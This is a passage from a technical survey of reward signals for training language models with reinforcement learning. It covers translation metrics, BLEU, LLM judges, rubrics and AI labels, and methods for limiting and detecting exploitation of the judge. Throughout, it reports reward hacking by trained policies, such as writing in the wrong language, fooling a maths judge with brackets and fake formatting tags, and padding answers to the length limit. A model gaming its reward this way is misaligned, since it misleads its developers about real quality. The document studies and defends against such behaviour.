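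Models can also be trained to imitate the references. Ordinary fine-tuning on the parallel data gave the 7B model an XCOMET score of 84.8 into English and 74.3 into Chinese. Both scores were higher than those from training on BLEU, so the references were more useful as examples than as the basis of a word-overlap score. A reinforcement learning run scored higher still, at 86.2 and 76.4. The paper describes this run as using CometKiwi alone, but its scores are identical to those of the summed reward, so it's unclear which reward produced them. He and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning on source sentences did better than training on noisy parallel text.

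### Scoring translations one at a time or as a group

Most judges score each output in a group separately, so they may give all of them full marks even if one is clearly the best. This leaves GRPO with no reward differences to learn from.

In *GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 28% to 64% of translations the maximum score, depending on the dataset, when it scored them one at a time, and 22% to 40% when it scored each group together. Scoring in groups also raised its average accuracy at ranking translations from 56% to 70%. On a set of idioms, slang and technical terms, its accuracy at preferring an expert's translation to a weaker model's rose from 51% to 89%.

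Running Gemini throughout training would cost too much, so Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter judge, GRRM, on groups of two to four translations that Gemini had ranked. GRRM writes out a comparison of the translations and then scores all of them. It was itself trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for the share of pairs it put in the right order:

$$R_{\text{acc}}=\frac{2}{G(G-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathbb{1}\big[\operatorname{sgn}(r_i-r_j)=\operatorname{sgn}(q_i-q_j)\big]$$

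Here r is GRRM's score, q is Gemini's, and G is the number of translations in the group. If Gemini ranks three translations A, B, C and GRRM ranks them A, C, B, they agree on the order of two of the three pairs, so the reward is 0.67.

They then trained the same fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B model with each of five rewards, using translation data in ten languages. Of the five, only BLEURT uses a reference. The Bradley–Terry model, the single-output judge and GRRM were all trained on Gemini's labels for Chinese–English text. The table shows scores from gpt-oss-120b, a language model that graded the translations using references. "Seven languages" is the average for translation from English into seven European languages, and the last two columns cover the difficult idioms and terms.

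| Reward | Chinese–English | English–Chinese | English into seven languages | Difficult, into English | Difficult, into Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 85.5 | 76.8 | 65.7 | 80.8 | 74.3 |
| BLEURT | 88.2 | 85.5 | 82.0 | 83.4 | 81.9 |
| CometKiwi | 88.8 | 84.5 | 75.4 | 82.6 | 79.4 |
| Bradley–Terry model | 88.9 | 77.0 | 64.9 | 85.6 | 66.9 |
| Single-output judge | 89.0 | 45.5 | 8.2 | 84.3 | 46.4 |
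| GRRM | 89.9 | 87.9 | 83.9 | 87.3 | 84.4 |

The single-output judge and the Bradley–Terry model taught the policy to write English when it should have written another language. This did no harm when the target language was English, so a developer who tested only translation into English would have seen an improvement with every reward.

The Bradley–Terry model's poor result would also have been hard to predict from a ranking test. The model's average accuracy was 62%, slightly above the 60% for a large version of CometKiwi. Yet the policy trained with it scored ten points lower on the seven languages than the policy trained with a smaller CometKiwi.

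BLEURT and CometKiwi allow a fairly direct comparison of a reference-based reward with quality estimation, because neither was used to grade the translations. They performed about equally from Chinese into English, but BLEURT led by 6.6 points on the seven languages. The reference-based reward used by Feng and colleagues counted matching words, whereas BLEURT was trained to assess meaning, so their results don't necessarily contradict these.

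The advantage of group scoring is less certain than it looks in the table. GRRM was trained on Gemini's group rankings, while the single-output judge was trained on Gemini's less accurate individual scores, so the two judges differed in label quality as well as method. The result also depends on the grader. On BLEURT, the policy trained with CometKiwi scored higher than the GRRM policy on the ordinary Chinese-English test sets in both directions (68.7 against 67.4 and 65.3 against 64.8). GRRM's score on the seven languages also matches the score from another grader elsewhere in the paper to two decimal places, which may be a copying error.

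Because GRRM ranks translations against each other, it can reward the best of four bad translations as strongly as the best of four good ones. It also has to generate text for every group, which makes it slower than CometKiwi.

### BLEU and reward models in instruction following

Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *BLEUBERI* that BLEU agreed with people's choices between chatbot responses almost as often as a reward model did, even though it seems poorly suited to general requests, which can have many good answers. On about 900 pairs, BLEU matched the human choice 74.2% of the time when it had five reference answers written by language models. A reward model with 8 billion parameters reached 76.7%, and always choosing the longer response reached 65.1%. BLEU's agreement depended on the quality of the reference, and was only 60.9% with a single reference from a very small model.

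Chang and colleagues then trained three models with GRPO for one pass through the same 5,000 prompts. The reward was either BLEU against one reference or the score of the 8B reward model. GPT-4.1-mini graded the results on four benchmarks. The table gives the averages, with ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers for comparison. The Llama model had already gone through a round of such fine-tuning.

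| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Fine-tuning on references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |

Training with BLEU as the reward scored within 1.3 points of training with the reward model for the larger Qwen model, and slightly higher for Llama. The random reward improved Qwen2.5-7B by only one point, so the improvement here depended on the reward. Scoring with BLEU was also up to 48 times faster.

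Two annotators compared 120 pairs of outputs from Qwen2.5-7B, with one output in each pair from a model trained with BLEU and the other from a model trained with a reward model. One annotator found the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the other in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so the second annotator may have preferred the other model's answers more often. Both annotators were co-authors, but they had not seen any outputs beforehand.

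The main confound is the choice of prompts. Chang and colleagues took mostly writing tasks, where BLEU had matched human judgments well, and trained on the prompts where the starting model had the lowest BLEU scores. Selecting prompts by the reward model's scores instead made little difference to the reward-model run, so selecting them by BLEU probably did not put that run at a disadvantage. The focus on writing may still have helped the BLEU run, since BLEU matched human judgments poorly on mathematics.

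A later experiment was less favourable to BLEU. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) compared several rewards by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 examples. The model's average over five benchmarks was 40.9 before training. It fell to 39.4 after training on BLEU, but rose to 44.3 with a reward model and 43.5 with a generative reward model, which writes out its judgment. The paper's own reward, which uses references as BLEU does, reached 46.3.

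BLEU did raise the score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 34.3 to 39.6. But it lowered the score on IFEval, where programs check whether a response obeys its constraints, from 76.8 to 69.2. The reward model left the IFEval score almost unchanged, at 76.0. A difference in starting models could explain why the later paper's results differ from those of Chang and colleagues. Chang and colleagues started from models that were still learning to answer requests, and copying a reference's wording may help such models. The later paper started from a model that already followed instructions well, which copying may harm.

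A language model can use a reference more flexibly than BLEU does. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), a model judged its own outputs with or without a reference answer. Training on the judgments made with references worked better than training on those made without, and better than fine-tuning on the references themselves. It was comparable to training with ArmoRM, a strong reward model. Yoon and colleagues' comparison of CALIF with judge-based rewards suggests that a signal that takes little compute can also compete with a large judge on this kind of task.

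### Giving the judge a reference in medicine

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured more directly what a reference adds. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 3,500 medical prompts from HealthBench and tested the policies on 1,000 others. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in every training run. In the simplest run, it rated each response from 1 to 10. In the others, it also saw a reference answer or a rubric written for that prompt, and still gave a single rating.

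| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4 |
| Judge sees only prompt and response | 23.9 |
| Judge also sees a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Judge sees a rubric written without a reference | 32.0 |
| Judge sees a rubric written from a reference | 35.9 |
| Judge sees a rubric written by physicians | 34.8 |

Showing the judge a reference added 7.8 points. A rubric that o3-mini wrote without a reference produced about the same gain. Much of the benefit therefore came from giving the judge something specific to check. References still improved the rubrics by 3.9 points. In another set of runs, a policy trained with rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without references reached 34.2, close to the result with physicians' rubrics, so a stronger model's knowledge can replace part of what a reference supplies.

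HealthBench grades responses by rubric, which favours policies trained on rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to grade their trained policies, so a policy that had learned to exploit this judge could score well on the test too. Mahmoud and colleagues later found that the same judge credited a similar policy with meeting many criteria it had not met.

Multiple-choice questions are a better check because their answers are fixed. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the rubric-trained policy scored up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than the policy trained on plain ratings. It did slightly better than the policy whose judge was given a reference.

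In one variation, removing all the "pitfall" criteria, which describe mistakes to avoid, left the HealthBench score at 37.2. This result is relevant to Mahmoud and colleagues' suggestion that rubrics need more criteria about errors. Gunjal and colleagues suspect the pitfall criteria were too vague, because a language model wrote them and had to guess which mistakes the policy would make.

### Human labels and AI labels

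A language model can also replace people in labeling the preferences that a reward model learns from. This is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained two reward models on the same pairs of outputs, one with the original human labels and one with labels from PaLM 2 L, a large Google model. They then used each reward model to train the same much smaller policy, and people judged the results.

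People preferred summaries from the policy trained on AI labels to those from the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the policy trained on human labels. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. When the two policies were compared directly, neither had a significant advantage. On a third task, avoiding harmful replies, people rated 88% of replies harmless after training on AI labels, 76% after training on human labels and 64% before training. Combining both kinds of label brought no improvement over human labels alone. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

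A human label recorded only which option was preferred, while an AI label gave probabilities, such as 60% to 40%, from which the reward model could learn how close the choice was. The large model's labels for summaries matched human choices 78% of the time, slightly more often than people agreed with one another. But the team had kept only the pairs on which the human labeller was confident, so the 78% comes from easier cases.

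Higher agreement also did not clearly produce a better policy. When a model the size of the policy supplied the labels, agreement on summaries fell to 62.7%, but people still preferred the trained policy to the starting model 68% of the time, which was not significantly different from 71%. Using this small model to score outputs directly, without a reward model, raised the figure to 74%. Lee and colleagues suggest that direct scoring helps because the policy learns from the language model's own judgments instead of a reward model's copy of them, and because the language model does not go out of date as the policy changes.

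Newer work suggests that the best source of labels depends on the training algorithm. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) labelled dialogue data with a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. With IPO, human judges preferred the model trained on the probe's labels to one trained on 50,000 original labels in 76.2% of comparisons. With DPO, which the paper found to be the most sensitive to wrong labels, the probe's labels did worse than the original ones. Each result comes from 250 comparisons by four annotators.

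AI labels still often differ from human ones. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), a language model's labels matched users' choices on 68% of pairs from a public chatbot comparison site. A high benchmark score also doesn't guarantee useful labels. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that a reward model beat its language-model judge on a standard test, but that data labelled with the reward model's scores produced significantly worse models in early experiments.

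Human labels can also improve. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the same annotators labeled three similar sets of pairs with different amounts of help. Notes on the task and the qualities to look for raised the resulting reward model's score by 1.1 points. Adding search engines and strong language models raised it by 3.2. The experiment did not train a policy, but it suggests that people could have provided better labels than the ones Lee and colleagues used.

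### Correct answers, judges and preferences on one model

*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* comes closest to a three-way comparison, because one model learns from references, from a generative judge and from a reward model. But it uses open-ended requests, which have no single correct answer, so it provides little evidence about exact checks.

Answers in mathematics can be checked exactly, but comparisons there seldom include a reward trained on human preferences. In the runs by Chen and colleagues, rewards based on true answers worked slightly better than rewards based on a language model's verdicts. *Silence the Judge* (2026) compared a rule-based check and a GPT-4o judge with a reward computed from the policy's hidden states, its internal representation of each answer. This reward is higher for answers closer to the centre of the group. The paper reports that it produced accuracy at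 least as good as the other two did, and that training was about twice as fast as with GPT-4o. But the reward favours agreement among answers, so it carries the same risk as majority voting.

The form of the reward matters even when the reference answers are the same. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) tested three rewards on models that answer questions by searching for information. Rewarding only exact matches with the reference gave the worst results in all three repetitions, even when the test was scored by exact matches. Giving partial credit for words shared with the reference worked better.

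All the experiments with human preferences used a reward model or a fixed set of labels in place of people during training. Many runs were also short, with Feng and colleagues and Chang and colleagues making one pass through their data and Yang and colleagues making two. Evidence about long training comes mainly from experiments described earlier, such as Rentschler and Roberts giving a self-judging model the true answers to a few prompts.

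In the table below, "controlled" means at least one experiment changed the signal or its quality while keeping the rest of the training nearly the same. "Reasoning" means the entry follows from how the signal works.

| | Ground truth | Quality estimation | Human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per new input | A reference or a set of tests, then usually cheap scoring (reasoning) | Computing time for the judge (reasoning) | A person's time for each judgment, or computing time once a reward model exists (reasoning) |
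| Range of tasks | Best where a program can check the answer (reasoning); references can also help with open-ended requests (controlled) | Any task with a competent judge (reasoning) | Any task where people can recognise a good output (reasoning) |
| Typical error | Rejects good answers in an unexpected form (controlled) | Overrates outputs with an obvious fault, such as the wrong language (controlled) | Favours convincing but wrong answers (controlled, small models) |
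| Long training | Stable with an exact check, but can collapse if the policy can repeat an error that the check accepts (controlled) | The score can keep rising while quality falls; some true answers can prevent this (controlled, one small model) | Quality can fall if the reward model stays fixed (reasoning); new labels during training help (controlled, simulated labels in a video game) |

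## How can exploitation of the judge be limited and noticed?

Developers can strengthen the judge, change how training uses its scores, or check the policy with measures not used in training. The rules on length and language strengthened the judge and rescued NLLB's translations, but they worked because He and colleagues already knew which errors to look for.

### Combining several judges

If one judge overrates a bad output, other judges may not. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data. The models differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting values of the final scoring layer. The team then combined the five scores by taking their mean, taking the lowest, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement:

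$$r(x,y)=\mathrm{mean}_i\, r_i(x,y)-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_i\, r_i(x,y)$$

Suppose four judges give a bad letter 0.2 and the fifth mistakenly gives it 3.0, while all five give a good letter 0.6. The bad letter's mean is 0.76, so averaging ranks it first. Its lowest score is 0.2, and the disagreement penalty with λ = 0.5 reduces its mean to 0.13, so both cautious rules rank the good letter first.

The experiments followed the design of Gao and colleagues, using a large reward model's scores as the measure of true quality. In some runs, the team also reversed 25% of the preference labels to imitate human disagreement. When best-of-n chose from up to 12,500 responses, true quality did not decline under either cautious rule, but with noisy labels it still declined under the mean. With PPO, the cautious rules only reduced the decline. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped the decline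 with almost no loss of final quality, whereas a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which clearly lowered final quality.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that the reward models in an ensemble can share mistakes, which limits this method. The team pretrained five copies of a language model from scratch with different random seeds and turned each copy into five reward models. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But when given the same 16 outputs to choose from, two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different ones more than half the time. Reward models from the same pretraining run were more likely to share mistakes, so ensembles that mixed pretraining runs worked better than ensembles from a single run. Both kinds beat a single reward model.

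Neither kind stopped reward hacking. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for general quality, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. To see why, split each judge's score into true quality q, an error c that all the judges share, and an error e_i of its own:

$$r_i = q + c + e_i$$

Averaging the scores reduces the evaluators' separate errors, and taking the lowest score guards against the largest of them, but both methods leave the shared error c unchanged in the combined score. It does not show up as disagreement either, because adding the same amount to every score does not change the variance. The four averaged evaluators of Rentschler and Roberts had this problem.

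Combining scores from several reward models also requires a common scale, which models trained on choices between outputs lack. A model that scores everything ten points lower than the others would always give the lowest score. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

Later work reduced the computation that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one model three scoring layers and reached about the same true quality as three separate reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes other versions that add small trainable modules to one model or average the parameters of several. But Eisenstein and colleagues note that such methods have only combined models with the same pretraining, so they save computation but lose the diversity that helped most.

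### Retraining the judge on the policy's current outputs

A developer can also have people label the policy's current outputs during training and update the judge with those labels. Without such updates, a policy can exploit whatever the early labels didn't cover, as happened with the endless rallies in Pong.

The timing of the labels matters as well as their number. If 1% of outputs contain a new exploit, a random sample of 200 includes at least one 87% of the time, but one or two labels may not change the judge much. Once the exploit reaches 10% of outputs, a sample of the same size contains about 20. Updating the judge therefore tends to correct an exploit after it has begun to spread, and only if the labellers recognise it as a fault. True answers can help in a similar way, even if they cover only 1% of prompts, the share Rentschler and Roberts used.

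### Attacking a rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find a rubric's gaps before the policy exploits them. One language model writes a response that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. A verifier confirms that the response earns full marks, and another model confirms that the defect is real and serious. A repair model then rewrites the rubric. The method keeps the new version only if the bad response now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model approves the changes. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

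In the earlier example of a letter to a landlord, an attacker could write a letter that meets every criterion but gives the wrong address. Adding a criterion for the address would fix this.

On nine sets of response pairs in which one response was known to be better, the repaired rubrics picked the better response 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt and 74.0% for the best competing method. Most of the gain depended on the attacker writing an actual response, since accuracy was 71.7% when it only described possible defects. The number of criteria hardly changed, so the gain did not come from longer lists.

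Which model writes the rubric can matter more than the repairs. On one group of tests, repairs raised the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rubrics from 62% to 74%, but GLM-5.1's rubrics reached 85% without repairs and 86% with them.

Training with the repaired rubrics as rewards gave the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of policy and measure, but many of the margins were small. For Qwen3-4B, the length-adjusted win rate on one benchmark was 42.4% with repaired rubrics and 42.2% with the next best method. GPT-4.1 graded all these results, and the paper doesn't track rubric scores against quality during training, so its evidence that the repairs reduced reward hacking is indirect. The method also repairs only the defects that the attacker finds, and a mistake by the model that confirms defects can add a bad criterion to the rubric.

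### Avoiding steep rewards

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty, which limits how far the policy moves, gave no better true quality than stopping early. Gradient regularisation, which Ackermann and colleagues tested in February 2026, lets the policy move freely but discourages it from settling where small changes have large effects on the reward:

$$\max_\phi\ J(\phi)-\gamma\,\|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\|^2$$

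Here φ stands for the policy's parameters, J for its average proxy reward and γ for the strength of the penalty. The gradient ∇J measures how steeply the reward changes as the parameters change.

The penalty is based on the assumption that two answers with nearly the same meaning should be about equally good, so if a stray bracket raises an answer's score from 1 to 5, the judge is probably wrong. Such errors create steep, narrow peaks in the reward, and the penalty steers training towards regions where the reward is flatter. To apply the penalty, the team calculates the gradient, shifts the parameters slightly along it and calculates the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients shows how to make the slope gentler. The extra calculation raised the time for one policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly mattered because generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

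The table compares this method with having no safeguard, a KL penalty, and a KL penalty whose reference policy the team regularly updated to the current policy. The scores for instructions are the percentage of prompts on which a grader preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer, and the scores for mathematics are the percentage of correct answers. The model judge for mathematics was a small language model that also received the true answer.

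| Safeguard | Instructions, 0.5B | Instructions, 3B | Maths, exact check, 0.5B | Maths, model judge, 0.5B | Maths, model judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.8 | 26.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| None | 12.8 | 44.2 | 52.1 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 52.8 | 44.2 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Moving KL reference | 17.4 | 49.2 | – | – | – |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5 | 59.2 | 56.2 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

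The judge mattered most in the last column, where a policy trained without a safeguard learned to fool it with brackets and invented formatting tags, and accuracy fell almost to zero. With an exact check, the KL penalty held the smaller model back, while gradient regularisation still helped. In the instruction experiments, GPT-4.1-Nano both supplied the preferences for the reward model and graded the policies, so the results show less exploitation of the reward model but don't show that people would prefer the answers.

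In a run without a safeguard, the gradient also grew as the exploitation began, so a developer could use it as a warning sign without extra computation. But this would fail if the judge overrated a broad class of outputs about equally. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could then even encourage exploitation, though they saw no such case. Translations into the wrong language may be an example, since MetricX gave high scores to fluent text in several wrong languages. The theory also assumes that outputs vary continuously, but text does not.

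### Changing which criteria count

A policy can exploit a rubric more easily if the same criteria earn points at every step. In Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, the remedy is to leave out a random share f of the criteria at each training step, always keeping at least three. If m_k is 1 for a criterion that stays and 0 for one that does not, the reward is

$$\tilde r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_k m_k w_k c_k(x,y)}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

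All responses to the same prompt are scored on the same criteria, because GRPO could not compare them fairly otherwise. The judge still grades the full list in one call, so the method needs no extra calls.

Suppose one response leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both have an average lead of 2 points. But the first response loses its whole lead half the time, while the second does so only one time in 16. So the reward for being better in several ways is steadier than the reward for satisfying one heavily weighted criterion. The team offers this as an intuition, not a proven explanation.

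They trained Qwen3-8B on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy on separate prompts. The table gives these scores.

| Criteria left out | Medicine: best | Medicine: steps 400–600 | Science: best | Science: steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
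| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline after the peak. An ordinary run stopped at its best point would have scored higher than a dropout run that continued, by about 1 point in medicine and 10 in science. Early stopping is therefore the stronger remedy if the developer has a trustworthy way to find the peak, and dropout is useful when that is uncertain. (The best scores are slightly flattering, because each is the highest of many noisy measurements.)

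The team also compared dropout with POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the responses in a group differ. In medicine, POW3R scored 27.0 late in training, below the run with no intervention. The team had to omit parts of the original POW3R method, so this is not a full test of it. Dropping about 60% of the criteria also did worse than dropping none.

Rubrics often state the same requirement twice. If ordinary dropout has a 50% chance of leaving out each copy, it leaves out both only 25% of the time. Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and leaves them out together. It scored between 0.8 and 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the six published comparisons.

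Nearly every setting had only one training run, and the exception shows how much scores can vary by chance. For the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine, two runs with the same 50% dropout scored 26.2 and 23.1, while the run without dropout scored 23.2. The two block-dropout runs scored 25.1 and 25.9, both between the two ordinary-dropout scores. The medical gains are therefore uncertain. The largest model's 7-point gain in science is more convincing, though its dropout runs still fell 16 to 18 points from their peaks.

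### Why a second metric can be misleading

To find the peak, developers often track a metric they did not use in training, but this helps less if the metric shares the judge's errors. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this problem metric interference, which occurs when developers use the same or related metrics both to improve a system and to evaluate it.

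*Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) provides the clearest evidence. In one experiment, COMET-QE chose the best of up to 200 candidate translations, and people rated the results from 1 to 5. The table compares the ordinary translations with those COMET-QE chose.

| Model and direction | COMET | BLEURT | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, English–German | 0.58 → 0.60 | 0.738 → 0.746 | 36.0 → 29.8 | 4.28 → 4.19 |
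| Large, English–Russian | 0.54 → 0.62 | 0.695 → 0.713 | 23.9 → 20.3 | 3.62 → 3.25 |
| Small, English–German | 0.30 → 0.41 | 0.664 → 0.685 | 29.1 → 27.4 | 3.68 → 3.67 |
| Small, English–French | 0.48 → 0.56 | 0.653 → 0.663 | 38.1 → 35.6 | 3.92 → 3.63 |

In all four settings, COMET and BLEURT scores rose while human ratings fell, though one fall was negligible. A developer who checked COMET-QE against both metrics would have seen all three learned metrics rise, even though human raters found no improvement. Detailed error annotation of the two large models' output also showed that their translations got worse.

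BLEU moved in the same direction as the human ratings here, but it isn't a dependable substitute for them. In the same study, a different way of choosing translations lowered BLEU for the large English–German model from 36.0 to 34.3, while the human rating rose slightly, from 4.28 to 4.33. Disagreement between BLEU and learned metrics doesn't show which is right, but it is a reason to read the outputs.

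Shared errors explain the result. Suppose the errors of two metrics are jointly normal with equal variance and correlation ρ. If the first metric overrates the selected outputs by 2 points on average, the second overrates them by an average of 2ρ points. With ρ = 0.6, the second metric rises by 1.2 points even if quality has not changed. Learned translation metrics tend to share errors because they learn from similar human ratings and often use similar models.

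Pombal and colleagues found this pattern in individual translations. They used COMET to choose among 20 translations from English into Chinese, then compared the choices with the model's ordinary output. Where ChrF showed no change, COMET still rose by almost 2 points on average. When one ordinary system leads another by that much, people normally prefer the higher-scoring one about 95% of the time. Choosing with BLEURT also inflated COMET scores, though less. In the 2024 WMT competition, a system that used COMET in this way ranked first in all 11 language pairs on automatic metrics, but not in human evaluation.

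The team's correction, MintAdjust, learns to predict COMET scores from other metrics, using translations that COMET did not influence. It then replaces the suspect COMET scores with its predictions. The measure of how well COMET ranked that system against all its rivals stayed at 0.828, where 1 is perfect. Against the strongest rivals, it rose from 0.678 to 0.685. This improvement is too small for the correction to replace human ratings.

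### Watching two judges diverge

*Rubric Dropout* compares the training judge with a stronger judge from another model family. Both judges grade the same responses, using prompts and rubrics that were not part of training. The stronger judge costs 20 times as much, so it grades responses only during periodic checks.

The proxy-gold gap is the training judge's score minus the stronger judge's. The overclaim fraction is the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the stronger judge rejects. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria. The training judge accepts eight, and the stronger judge accepts four of those and one that the training judge rejects. The gap is 80% − 50%, or 30 percentage points, while the overclaim fraction is 40%. The gap is smaller because the criterion that only the stronger judge accepts offsets one of the four overclaims.

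In the medical run without dropout, the stronger judge's score peaked around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. The gap grew from 29 points to 44. At step 600, the training judge accepted 41.5% of criteria that the stronger judge rejected, and the reverse happened for only 2.5%.

The size of the gap between the two judges' scores at any one time is weak evidence of exploitation, since one judge may be stricter. But a constant difference in strictness cannot explain why one score rises while the other falls. This divergence could still be misleading if the stronger judge's errors change as the policy changes, for example if it gives low scores to a new style that readers would accept. Exploitation could also go unnoticed if both judges overrate the same new pattern, because their scores would not diverge.

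### A monitoring plan without references

Suppose a developer trains a model to write letters for tenants, using a rubric and a small language model as the judge. There are many good letters for any situation, so no reference is available. The developer can combine the following checks.

Before training, people compare pairs of letters for about 200 prompts and mark any serious faults. The developer tests the training judge and a judge from another model family against these labels. The test set should also include deliberately bad letters, such as repeated text or a polite letter with the wrong address, because ordinary letters are a poor test for rare flaws. An exposure audit like Lyu and colleagues' can then show which bad patterns the policy already produces and the judge accepts.

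Every 20 steps during training, both judges score letters written for the same set of held-out prompts. A program records each letter's length, repeated passages, headings and stock phrases, and whether it hits the length limit. Late in the science run without dropout, for example, every response reached the length limit. A person also reads some of the highest-scoring letters at each check, because the program counts only the patterns that someone has listed.

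The developer writes the stopping rule before training starts. Training might pause if the second judge's score stays below its previous best for three checks in a row while the training judge's score rises. In the medical run above, this rule would have paused training by step 300, three checks after the peak. A sudden rise in any counted pattern, or testers' complaints that something seems off, should also trigger a pause. OpenAI overrode such impressions before its GPT-4o update. After a pause, people compare letters from the latest version with letters from the version the second judge rated highest, without knowing which is which.

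If the two versions are equally good, the latest should win 50% of comparisons. To detect a fall from p₀ = 50% to p₁ = 45%, the developer needs

$$n=\left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2$$

comparisons. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, z_α is 1.645 and z_β is 0.842:

$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\times 0.5+0.842\times 0.497}{0.05}\right)^2\approx 617$$

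The alarm goes off if the latest version wins fewer than about 46.7% of these comparisons. The calculation assumes that each comparison uses a different prompt, every reader picks a winner, readers choose independently, and the developer tests only for a fall. The table shows how the number changes with the size of the fall and the standard of evidence.

| Test | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| Fall to 40% instead of 45% | 153 |
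| Fall to 45%, as calculated above | 617 |
| Testing for a change in either direction | 783 |
| 90% chance of detecting the fall | 853 |
| False-alarm risk of 1% per test | 1,001 |

The stricter false-alarm risk matters if people repeat the comparison during training. With five independent tests at 5% each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%. At 1% each, it is about 5%. A developer might therefore look only for large falls during training and save the full comparison for the version intended for release. With only the 200 prompts from the initial labelling, that final test would miss a fall to 45% about 59% of the time.

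Ties also increase the number of pairs needed. If readers call a third of the pairs equal and the developer discards them, 617 usable comparisons require 926 pairs. Asking three people about each pair provides less than three times the evidence, because they judge the same two letters. If their choices have a correlation of 0.5, the developer needs 1,234 judgments instead of 617, spread over 412 pairs.

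Comparing the new version directly with the previous one takes a quarter as many comparisons in total as measuring each version's win rate against a third system. With a third system, both win rates are uncertain, so detecting a drop from 50% to 45% takes about 1,233 comparisons per version.

At three minutes each, 617 comparisons take about 31 hours. Readers may need longer to check the facts in a letter, and a larger sample would not make up for rushing them.
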